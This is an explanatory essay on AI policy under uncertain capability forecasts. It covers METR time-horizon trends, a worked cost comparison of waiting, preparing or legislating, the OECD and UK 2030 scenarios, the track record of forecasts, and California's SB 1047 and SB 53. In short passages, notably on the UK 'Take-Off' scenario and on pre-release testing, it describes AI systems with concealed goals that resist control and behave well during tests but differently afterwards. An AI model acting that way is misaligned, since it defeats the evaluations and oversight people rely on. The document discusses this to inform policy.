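# AI policy under uncertain forecasts of capability gains: fairness, safety and malicious use

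## Forecasts of AI progress and the choice between acting and waiting

If a government starts drafting a law on artificial intelligence (AI) today, the law may take effect in two or three years, when developers will have replaced most of the systems the drafters knew. Forecasters can estimate roughly how capable the new systems will be if the recent trend holds, but they cannot reliably predict when a given ability will arrive or what harm it will do. Policymakers must therefore choose between acting on the forecasts, waiting for evidence, and taking less burdensome steps in between, such as requiring developers to report their test results.

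The choice comes up in three areas of policy. Fairness concerns AI systems that treat people worse because of their sex, race, age or disability, for instance when an employer uses them to sort job applications. Safety concerns systems that fail or escape the control of the people running them. Malicious use concerns people who use a working system for fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons.

### How forecasters measure progress

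Much of the debate is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming and analyzing images, whereas a traditional credit-scoring program does only one. Because newer models keep replacing the most capable ones, a rule for "frontier models" will cover different systems each year unless its drafters define the term with a fixed numerical threshold.

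One candidate is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training begins, which makes it convenient for regulators. But it measures what goes into a model, and the best models have lately improved for other reasons too. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that recent gains on hard reasoning problems had come largely without larger training runs. Developers had improved models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

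The other common yardstick measures what comes out. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it work through many steps, and runs each task six times. Finally it fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a human time *t*, the agent's estimated chance of success is

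P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*: when *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times set the task lengths were new to each task. METR likens them to freelancers or new hires, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

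*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes about fifteen months earlier, so the best horizon had grown about twelvefold, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

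METR needed the new tasks because models could already complete nearly all of the old ones. It had already marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one estimate of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new, harder tasks also have a weakness, because most of their human completion times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Few organizations would pay an expert to spend a week on a task just to time it.

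### What doubling does to a two-year law

In this field, *steady progress* means growth with a constant doubling time. This growth is still exponential, with each doubling adding as much as all the earlier growth combined. People who picture a straight line will badly underestimate what a steady forecast implies. *Accelerating progress* means that the doubling time gets shorter.

Suppose a legislature takes two years to turn a first draft into a rule in force. With a constant doubling time of *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) over that period. The table shows this growth for a doubling time of seven months, which is close to the long-run record, and for METR's figure of 3.6 months. It also includes an accelerating case, in which the doubling time starts at seven months and shrinks by a tenth with each doubling.

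| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, steady | 3.4 | about 11-fold | about 290 hours |
| 7 months at first, a tenth shorter each time | 4.0 | about 16-fold | about 430 hours |
| 3.6 months, steady | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 2,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 290 hours is a little over seven weeks of work, and the 2,700 hours in the last row are well over a working year. A law written around 27-hour tasks would be wrong in every row, but one that worked in the first row might be useless in the third.

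Over two years, the accelerating case differs only modestly from the steady one. Its first four doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months, or about 24 months in total. Over four years, the steady seven-month trend gives about 116-fold growth and the accelerating one about 2,000-fold. The accelerating pattern would have to break before 70 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. For a single round of legislation, though, the present doubling time matters more than whether it is shrinking.

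Estimates of the present doubling time depend on which period one extrapolates from. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged and corrected its task set in January and got about 196 days for the whole record, but 131 days for the period since 2023. The old tasks had given 165 days for that later period. The revision raises projected growth over two years from about 21-fold to about 48-fold. Even before the revision, the confidence interval around the 165-day estimate, 129 to 211 days, allowed anything from 11-fold to 50-fold growth.

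Together with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days), these figures are consistent with either continuing acceleration or a single switch, around 2024, from one steady rate of progress to a faster one. When METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Most of the fast period came later, so that comparison does not settle whether progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three metrics. All three lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models cheaply by reward. The group cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

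*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at a 3.6-month doubling time equals a little over four months of progress. The doubling time is the more robust of the two estimates, and also the more useful for deciding when a law should take effect.

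The second reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), casts doubt on treating each doubling as an equal step. It covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that crossed the easier range would have seemed to improve faster than they did. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, which gives some support to extending the recent part of the trend, though the longest tasks also have the poorest data.

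### Capability, use and harm

The forecasts so far have been of capability, meaning what a model will do when it is tested. Forecasts of use cover which tasks people and organizations will hand over to models, and how soon. Forecasts of harm cover who will be hurt, how badly, and how that compares with what would have happened without AI. The best data are on capability, although policymakers mostly care about harm.

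The gap between capability and use is already large. Unlike most ordinary work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the benchmark figures from scores on a different index, and he acknowledges objections to that index and the possibility that impossible tasks affected the results. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones, they would trail by a year and a half at METR's current rate. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly.

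A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Although this is only one employer's standard, the result shows that a model can lead a capability index without being ready to replace an employee. A forecast of job losses would need evidence of that readiness.

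Knowing how much people use an AI capability is not enough to work out how much harm it does either. In cybersecurity, criminals can use the same skill to exploit software flaws that engineers use to find and patch them, and Bengio and colleagues judged in 2025 that the net effect was unclear. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes many cases of AI being used for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited.

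Systems with very little capability can also cause harm, as when an employer uses a simple scoring program to reject thousands of applicants unfairly. Even the most capable model harms nobody while its developer keeps it switched off. Capability forecasts are therefore most useful for harms that require a new ability, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and much less useful for harms that depend mainly on how widely people use tools they already have.

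### The evidence dilemma and its predecessor

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. In their report, they describe this problem but do not recommend a policy. They consider a slowdown, continued growth and sharp acceleration all plausible before 2030, and official scenarios try to cover the same range.

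Part of the delay is unavoidable because people need time to adopt a tool, its effects need time to appear, and researchers need time to collect data on them. Secrecy also contributes. Before publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some tests are also inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove that the models posed a risk nor rule it out. The companies treated the failure to rule it out as sufficient reason to act. That choice is defensible, but the test results did not require it. Scholars disagree about how much evidence a legislature should demand before acting in the same way, and this dispute figured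 in California's efforts to regulate frontier models.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a version of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The first part is a problem of information, because nobody can easily predict a technology's effects until people have developed it thoroughly and use it widely. The second is a problem of power, because by then the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slower and more expensive than it would have been earlier.

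The *Collingridge dilemma* and the evidence dilemma overlap, but they differ on what may become entrenched. Collingridge worried about a technology that businesses and households had come to depend on. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a bad rule may become just as hard to remove once regulators have hired staff to enforce it and firms have paid to comply. Both can happen at once if a legislature passes a weak law early and the industry has grown too large to redirect by the time legislators find that the law misses the real problem.

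Forecasting addresses the information problem directly by predicting a technology's effects before they appear. Collingridge relied less on forecasting and recommended deliberate trial and error, with small steps, flexible designs, decentralized decisions, and mistakes that are minor and quick to learn from. This approach suits a technology that changes at the pace of human learning better than one whose abilities may grow a hundredfold in two years, since a mistake that is minor at the start of that period may be serious by the end. But the underlying idea of making a small sacrifice now to keep later choices open still applies, and simple arithmetic can show when it is worthwhile.

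### A worked choice between three policies

In a hypothetical case, a government must decide today how to respond to a possible future danger from AI. Progress over the next few years will be either slow, in which case the danger never arises, or fast, in which case it does. Losses are in arbitrary units and include everything that matters: money, missed benefits and injuries.

Adopting a full rule now costs 10 whether progress is slow or fast, and it prevents the damage. Waiting costs nothing if progress is slow. If progress is fast, waiting costs 110, with 100 in damage before the government reacts and 10 for the rule it must then adopt. The government can also prepare by making developers report test results, training inspectors and drafting the rule without enacting it. Preparation costs 2 if progress is slow and 32 if it is fast, because fast progress adds 10 for the rule and 20 in damage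 before the rule takes effect.

Let *p* be the probability of fast progress. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected cost of each policy.

| Policy | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 110 | 110*p* |
| Prepare | 2 | 32 | 2 + 30*p* |
| Full rule now | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting is cheapest when 110*p* is less than 2 + 30*p*, which means a probability below 2.5%. Preparation is cheapest from there to about 27%, where 2 + 30*p* reaches 10, and the full rule is cheapest above that. If preparation were not available, the government would switch from waiting to the full rule at about 9%. At that probability, either would cost 10 on average, whereas preparation would cost 4.7.

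Preparing is the right choice across a wide middle range of probabilities, so people can disagree about the forecast and still agree on what to do. A minister who puts the chance of fast progress at 5% and an adviser who puts it at 25% should both choose to prepare. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of their estimates falls outside the range.

The example also shows how much better forecasts could be worth. If the government knew in advance which kind of progress was coming, it would wait in the slow case and legislate in the fast one, at an expected cost of only 10*p*. With *p* at 9%, that is 0.9, compared with 4.7 for preparation, so perfect foresight would be worth up to 3.8. Perfect foresight is unavailable, but the calculation suggests that a government in this position could reasonably spend a fair amount on measurement, even measurement as imperfect as METR's.

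This comparison rests on assumptions that real cases seldom meet. The first is that everyone knows the costs. Suppose the early rule, written on thin evidence, prevents only half of the 100 in damage. Its expected cost becomes 10 + 50*p*, so preparation is better at every probability. This is a numerical example of the evidence dilemma's warning about premature rules. Preparation can also fail. If nobody reads the reports or uses the draft law, and the damage is no smaller than it would have been under waiting, the government has spent 2 for nothing.

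The second assumption is that people agree on the probability. The minister and the adviser could both accept preparation, but two people who put the probability at 1% and 40% could not, and the data on doubling times are uncertain enough for informed people to disagree that much. The government also needs a forecast of harm, so any probability taken from a capability trend would first have to be adjusted for uncertainty about whether the capability would be used and whether that use would cause harm.

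The third is neutrality to risk. The table treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1. Many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a catastrophe, especially an irreversible one. A crude way to represent this attitude is to square each loss before averaging, which gives large losses disproportionately more weight. Waiting is then best only below about 0.04%, and the full rule becomes the best choice at about 9% instead of 27%. Two governments with identical beliefs about AI but different attitudes to risk could therefore adopt opposite policies without either making a mistake.

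### When harm has already begun

The zero in the example reflects another assumption, that waiting does no harm if progress is slow. That may be about right for a danger that depends on abilities no model yet has, but it is wrong for discrimination. If an employer's software already rejects applicants because of their age or race, they lose jobs during the delay whether or not next year's models are any better.

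Suppose the example also includes a present harm that costs 5 over the period of delay and that only the full rule would stop. Waiting then costs 5 + 110*p* and preparation 7 + 30*p*. The boundary between those two stays at 2.5%, because the harm adds the same amount to both, but the full rule becomes the best choice from a probability of 10% instead of 27%. If the present harm costs more than 10, the full rule is best even when the chance of fast progress is zero. The forecast then no longer affects the decision, and the government needs evidence about the software in use today and about whether the rule would work.

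That evidence has to compare the harm with what would have happened otherwise. If human recruiters discriminated more than the software that replaced them, a rule that drives employers back to human recruiters could increase discrimination. A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. Delaying a rule spares developers and employers the expense of complying, while the rejected applicants, who had no say in the decision, bear the loss.

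The evidence dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues frame it, fits this kind of case less well than it fits biological weapons or loss of control. The 2026 edition of their report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of capability and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered. That choice is sensible for a report about emerging risks. But a government that applied the same framing to employment or credit law could easily treat discrimination as something to forecast, when it could be inspecting the records of firms that use the software now.

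## Government scenarios for 2030 and the record of past forecasts

When a rule depends on how fast AI improves, officials need some picture of the next few years. In 2026 two public bodies published scenarios, which describe several possible futures so that officials can test a plan against each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has four scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. The UK Government Office for Science has five, which also cover jobs, security and relations between countries. Neither body estimated how likely its scenarios are. A government that wants probabilities has to turn to forecasters, who have recently made large errors in both directions.

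### The OECD's four rates of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four OECD scenarios based on information available up to October 2025. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 can do little more than those of 2025, though businesses keep finding new uses for them. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined jobs that take a few hours or days. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI carries out many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general direction. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work.

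The authors interviewed experts, reviewed research on computing power, data, investment and algorithms, and concluded that the evidence did not rule out any of the four scenarios. They found a historical parallel for each one. For example, airliners became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially as new methods arrived. These parallels show that technologies have followed each pattern before, but they don't help predict which one AI will follow.

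To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues projected models' time horizons to mid-2030 for several kinds of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software | Web navigation | Simulated robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
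| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays constant | 24 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

The days in this table are probably 24-hour days. If GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes doubles every seven months, it will double about eight times between October 2025 and mid-2030 and reach about 580 hours, which is 24 days only if each day has 24 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the software figure for continued progress equals about three and a half months of work, although the scenario is described as one of month-long tasks.

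### Checking the scenarios against the current trend

The best public models had a software horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, according to METR. This is already almost seven times the 4 hours in the stalled scenario and less than one doubling short of the 2 days in the slow one. The OECD's assumptions implied a horizon of about 8 hours by then if progress continued and about 9 hours if it accelerated. METR used new tasks, so the comparison is loose. But even if systematic error inflated the 27 hours by a factor of 2.3, the most ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allows, the true figure would be about 12 hours, still above both projections.

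A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach that level in nine to ten months, around September 2027, nearly three years before the OECD's date. They would reach 580 hours in about 16 months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, models would reach the two levels in mid-2028 and mid-2029, still ahead of the OECD's schedule.

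All of this is weak evidence about work outside software. Hobbs and colleagues calculated the stalled scenario by doubling the performance of late 2025, so halving its figures gives the starting task lengths, measured by how long a person would take: about two hours for software, two minutes for web navigation and a minute and a half for simulated robotics. If progress continues, web navigation almost catches up with software, but only because they assume its task length doubles 13 times, about once every four months. They also score AI from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Even with continued progress, it reaches only 3 in social interaction, physical manipulation and robotics.

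Software also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results, which it can't do for a month of contract negotiations or hospital management. Even in software, real use trails test results, as Naam's comparison suggested. If a labor ministry finds in September 2027 that models can do month-long programming tasks, it should expect software jobs to change before most others.

### How the UK built its five scenarios

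The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, starts from six questions whose answers are important and very uncertain: how capable AI will become, who will have access to it, whether it will stay secure, how widely people will use it, whether it will replace workers, and how far countries will cooperate. Security here includes keeping AI under human control and away from malicious users.

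The office developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It began with five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations containing outcomes that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office treated job losses and the spread of AI as separate uncertainties, making six in total, and rewrote all the scenarios using newer evidence. It also added a more optimistic scenario to balance risks and opportunities.

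AI progress slows in *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. In *Slow Burn*, people limit what they let AI do, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. In *Open Frontier*, systems of about the same ability are available from many companies and countries, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Progress continues in *Augmented Growth*, where people supervise most work and many new jobs appear, and in *Transformation Economy*, where AI replaces large numbers of office workers. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading systems have concealed goals and resist control.

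The OECD scenarios vary only in capability, whereas the British scenarios show how the same capability can do different amounts of harm. But even at their lowest capability score, the British scenarios assume that AI systems will be substantially better in 2030 than in 2026, so a ministry that used only these scenarios would never test a plan against a plateau. None of the six British uncertainties covers discrimination, so a department responsible for equality law would have to add it.

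The office left probabilities out of scope because, it reasoned, under deep uncertainty nobody knows even the full range of possible outcomes, so more data or calculation cannot settle how likely each one is. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one into another, so their five probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. This is a reasonable position, but some policy choices depend on probabilities. In the worked choice between waiting, preparing and passing a full rule, waiting was best if the chance of fast progress was 1% and preparing was best if it was 5%. A minister can't use the scenarios to judge which of those numbers is closer to the truth.

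The office also left out any new action by the UK government, because officials are supposed to use the scenarios to judge such action. If a scenario included a successful law against AI-assisted cyberattacks, the attacks would be rare in it, and the law would look unnecessary. The exclusion is incomplete, because in *Augmented Growth* allied countries agree on safety standards that Britain would presumably have to help negotiate.

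### Testing one rule in three futures

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would require developers to test each frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. They would have to give the results to a regulator, which could delay the release. Officials can ask what the rule would achieve in each scenario and where it would fail.

If progress is slow, the tests stay useful for years because the models change little. In *Slow Burn* the rule would impose little burden, but it would prevent few harms because other defenses already contain most of them. The rule could prevent more harm in *Open Frontier*, where many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall a copy after release. But the law would not bind foreign developers, and residents could still download their untested models. The government would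 need agreements with other countries for the rule to do much good.

If progress continues, the main problem is keeping the tests up to date. Hour-long tasks are a poor measure of a model that can work for a month, and longer tasks take longer to prepare and run. The Government Office for Science expects evaluation to become harder as systems become more capable. During three months of testing, the best time horizon would grow by about a third if it doubles every seven months, and by almost 80% if it doubles every 3.6 months. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting the purpose of the tests in law while letting the regulator change their content, and by requiring developers to start testing before training is finished.

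If progress accelerates, testing a model at release is too late. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months, including to build its successor, before selling access to it. A model with concealed goals, like those in *Take-Off*, might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Because the United States controls access to the leading systems in that scenario, a British regulator would depend on American cooperation. The rule would have to apply from a model's first internal use, and inspectors would need to see how the developer had trained it.

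The power to update the tests is useful in all three futures and adds little burden, so there is a good case for including it from the start. Applying the rule to internal use is harder to justify, because it would burden developers for little benefit if progress were slow. Whether to include it depends on how likely acceleration is.

### How recent forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Many came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts, the public and *superforecasters* (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts). The table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

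| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Models complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
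| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI company leaders | Typically, an advance within six months | Six to 18 months |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better overall but still underestimated it, and their forecast for the mathematics result was almost 28 years too late. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly in Todd's judgment.

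The leaders look worse under stricter scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that had come due by September, of which one came true. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so they are not a fair sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd would treat it as nearly right. Todd's method is more useful for a government setting the start date of a law, because an error of a few months is usually tolerable.

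One-year forecasts have been better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, and Epoch AI compared them with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on simple computer use and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

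These respondents predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly. Several months later, Todd predicted a lower score, even though his forecast was for a date a year later than theirs, and he was still more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Whether forecasters in general "underestimated AI" therefore depends partly on which forecasters one counts.

### Forecasts of a sudden acceleration

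For a government deciding how much to prepare, the chance of a sudden acceleration matters more than next year's test scores. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

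The study measured progress as growth in *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and new algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold.

The participants then considered a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' estimate barely changed, rising to 20.5%. Evidence that AI could do this would therefore remove most of the disagreement over speed. A 167-hour horizon on METR's usual tasks would not be quite the same evidence, because those tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers.

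The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. They estimated the chance of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even under the assumption that progress accelerated threefold or tenfold.

This difference would matter in the worked example of choosing between three policies, where preparing was best for probabilities between 2.5% and about 27%. If acceleration automatically brought the danger, 8% and 20% would both fall in that range, and both groups should prepare. But if the relevant probability is that of an extreme event, the superforecasters should wait and the experts should prepare. The groups disagree about whether physical limits and human intervention would prevent the harm, and better measurements of AI capability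 would not settle that. The sample was tiny, and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so a cost-benefit analysis should not rely heavily on any of these percentages.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group regularly revises its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, made only slight changes.

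Three months later the forecast dates had moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

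Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, they estimated that AI alone had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. They then projected the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways, with central results between February 2027 and mid-2028.

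The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several rely on evidence from one company and one uses workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. The group got the February 2027 date by running its existing model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up. But that model had just given the speed-up very little chance, and the group could not establish why. The update is a strong reason to take acceleration seriously and measure it, but a much weaker reason to plan around a particular month.

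### Should governments correct forecasts upwards?

If forecasters have underestimated AI for 18 months, a government could assume that they still do and move every forecast date earlier. Past revisions give this approach some support. Forecasters who used all their information well would not revise in a predictable direction, because their forecasts would already reflect any change they expected. Yet some groups have made large revisions toward earlier dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two large expert surveys held a year apart.

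But many forecasters have already made the correction. Todd attributes the early misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's predictions often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After fixing both mistakes by the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts. Correcting forecasts that already use the faster trend would adjust for the same error twice. The misses are also not independent, because a single change in the rate of progress could make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low.

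A general correction would also have made some forecasts worse. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November, they and their colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. A government that had pushed its dates back because of the February result would have moved them in the wrong direction.

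The size and direction of the error also depend on what people were forecasting. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far. An article at Second Thoughts noted that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate, AI was speeding up developers by 17% of the predicted amount, while the overall score was 65%. The largest company's revenue was about $65 billion a year by September 2026, well above the scenario's $38 billion. The error in forecasts of test scores is therefore a poor guide to the error in forecasts of job losses or injuries.

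Older forecasts do not show a consistent bias either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". But Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

A better response to this record is to widen the range of dates in both directions. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answers to questions about AI in 2027. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be correct. The same overconfidence appeared throughout the survey. Moving such ranges toward faster progress would leave them just as narrow.

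When forecasts span a wide range of dates, as in the worked choice between three policies, a government has good reason to prepare for AI capabilities to arrive early, even if it thinks a late arrival is more likely. It also has reason to tie legal requirements to a model's measured abilities rather than to fixed dates. Such a requirement can work whether a model reaches the specified ability in 2027 or 2032, as long as the government pays someone to keep measuring.

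## California's move from a vetoed safety bill to a transparency law

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest AI models for dangerous abilities and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, partly because he thought it wasn't based on evidence. Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, a *transparency law*. It requires developers to disclose safety plans, test results and incidents, but sets no safety standard for the model itself. In the worked choice between three policies, this corresponds to rejecting the full rule and choosing to prepare.

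### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 mainly for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

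Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

The bill also would have required developers to undergo a yearly outside audit and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. A violation that harmed people or property, or threatened public safety, could have brought the developer a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest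 model covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### Newsom's request for a trajectory analysis

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill determined which models to cover by computing power and cost, which measure a model's size rather than its danger. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued. The bill also imposed strict standards on large models even when they performed basic functions. He further objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

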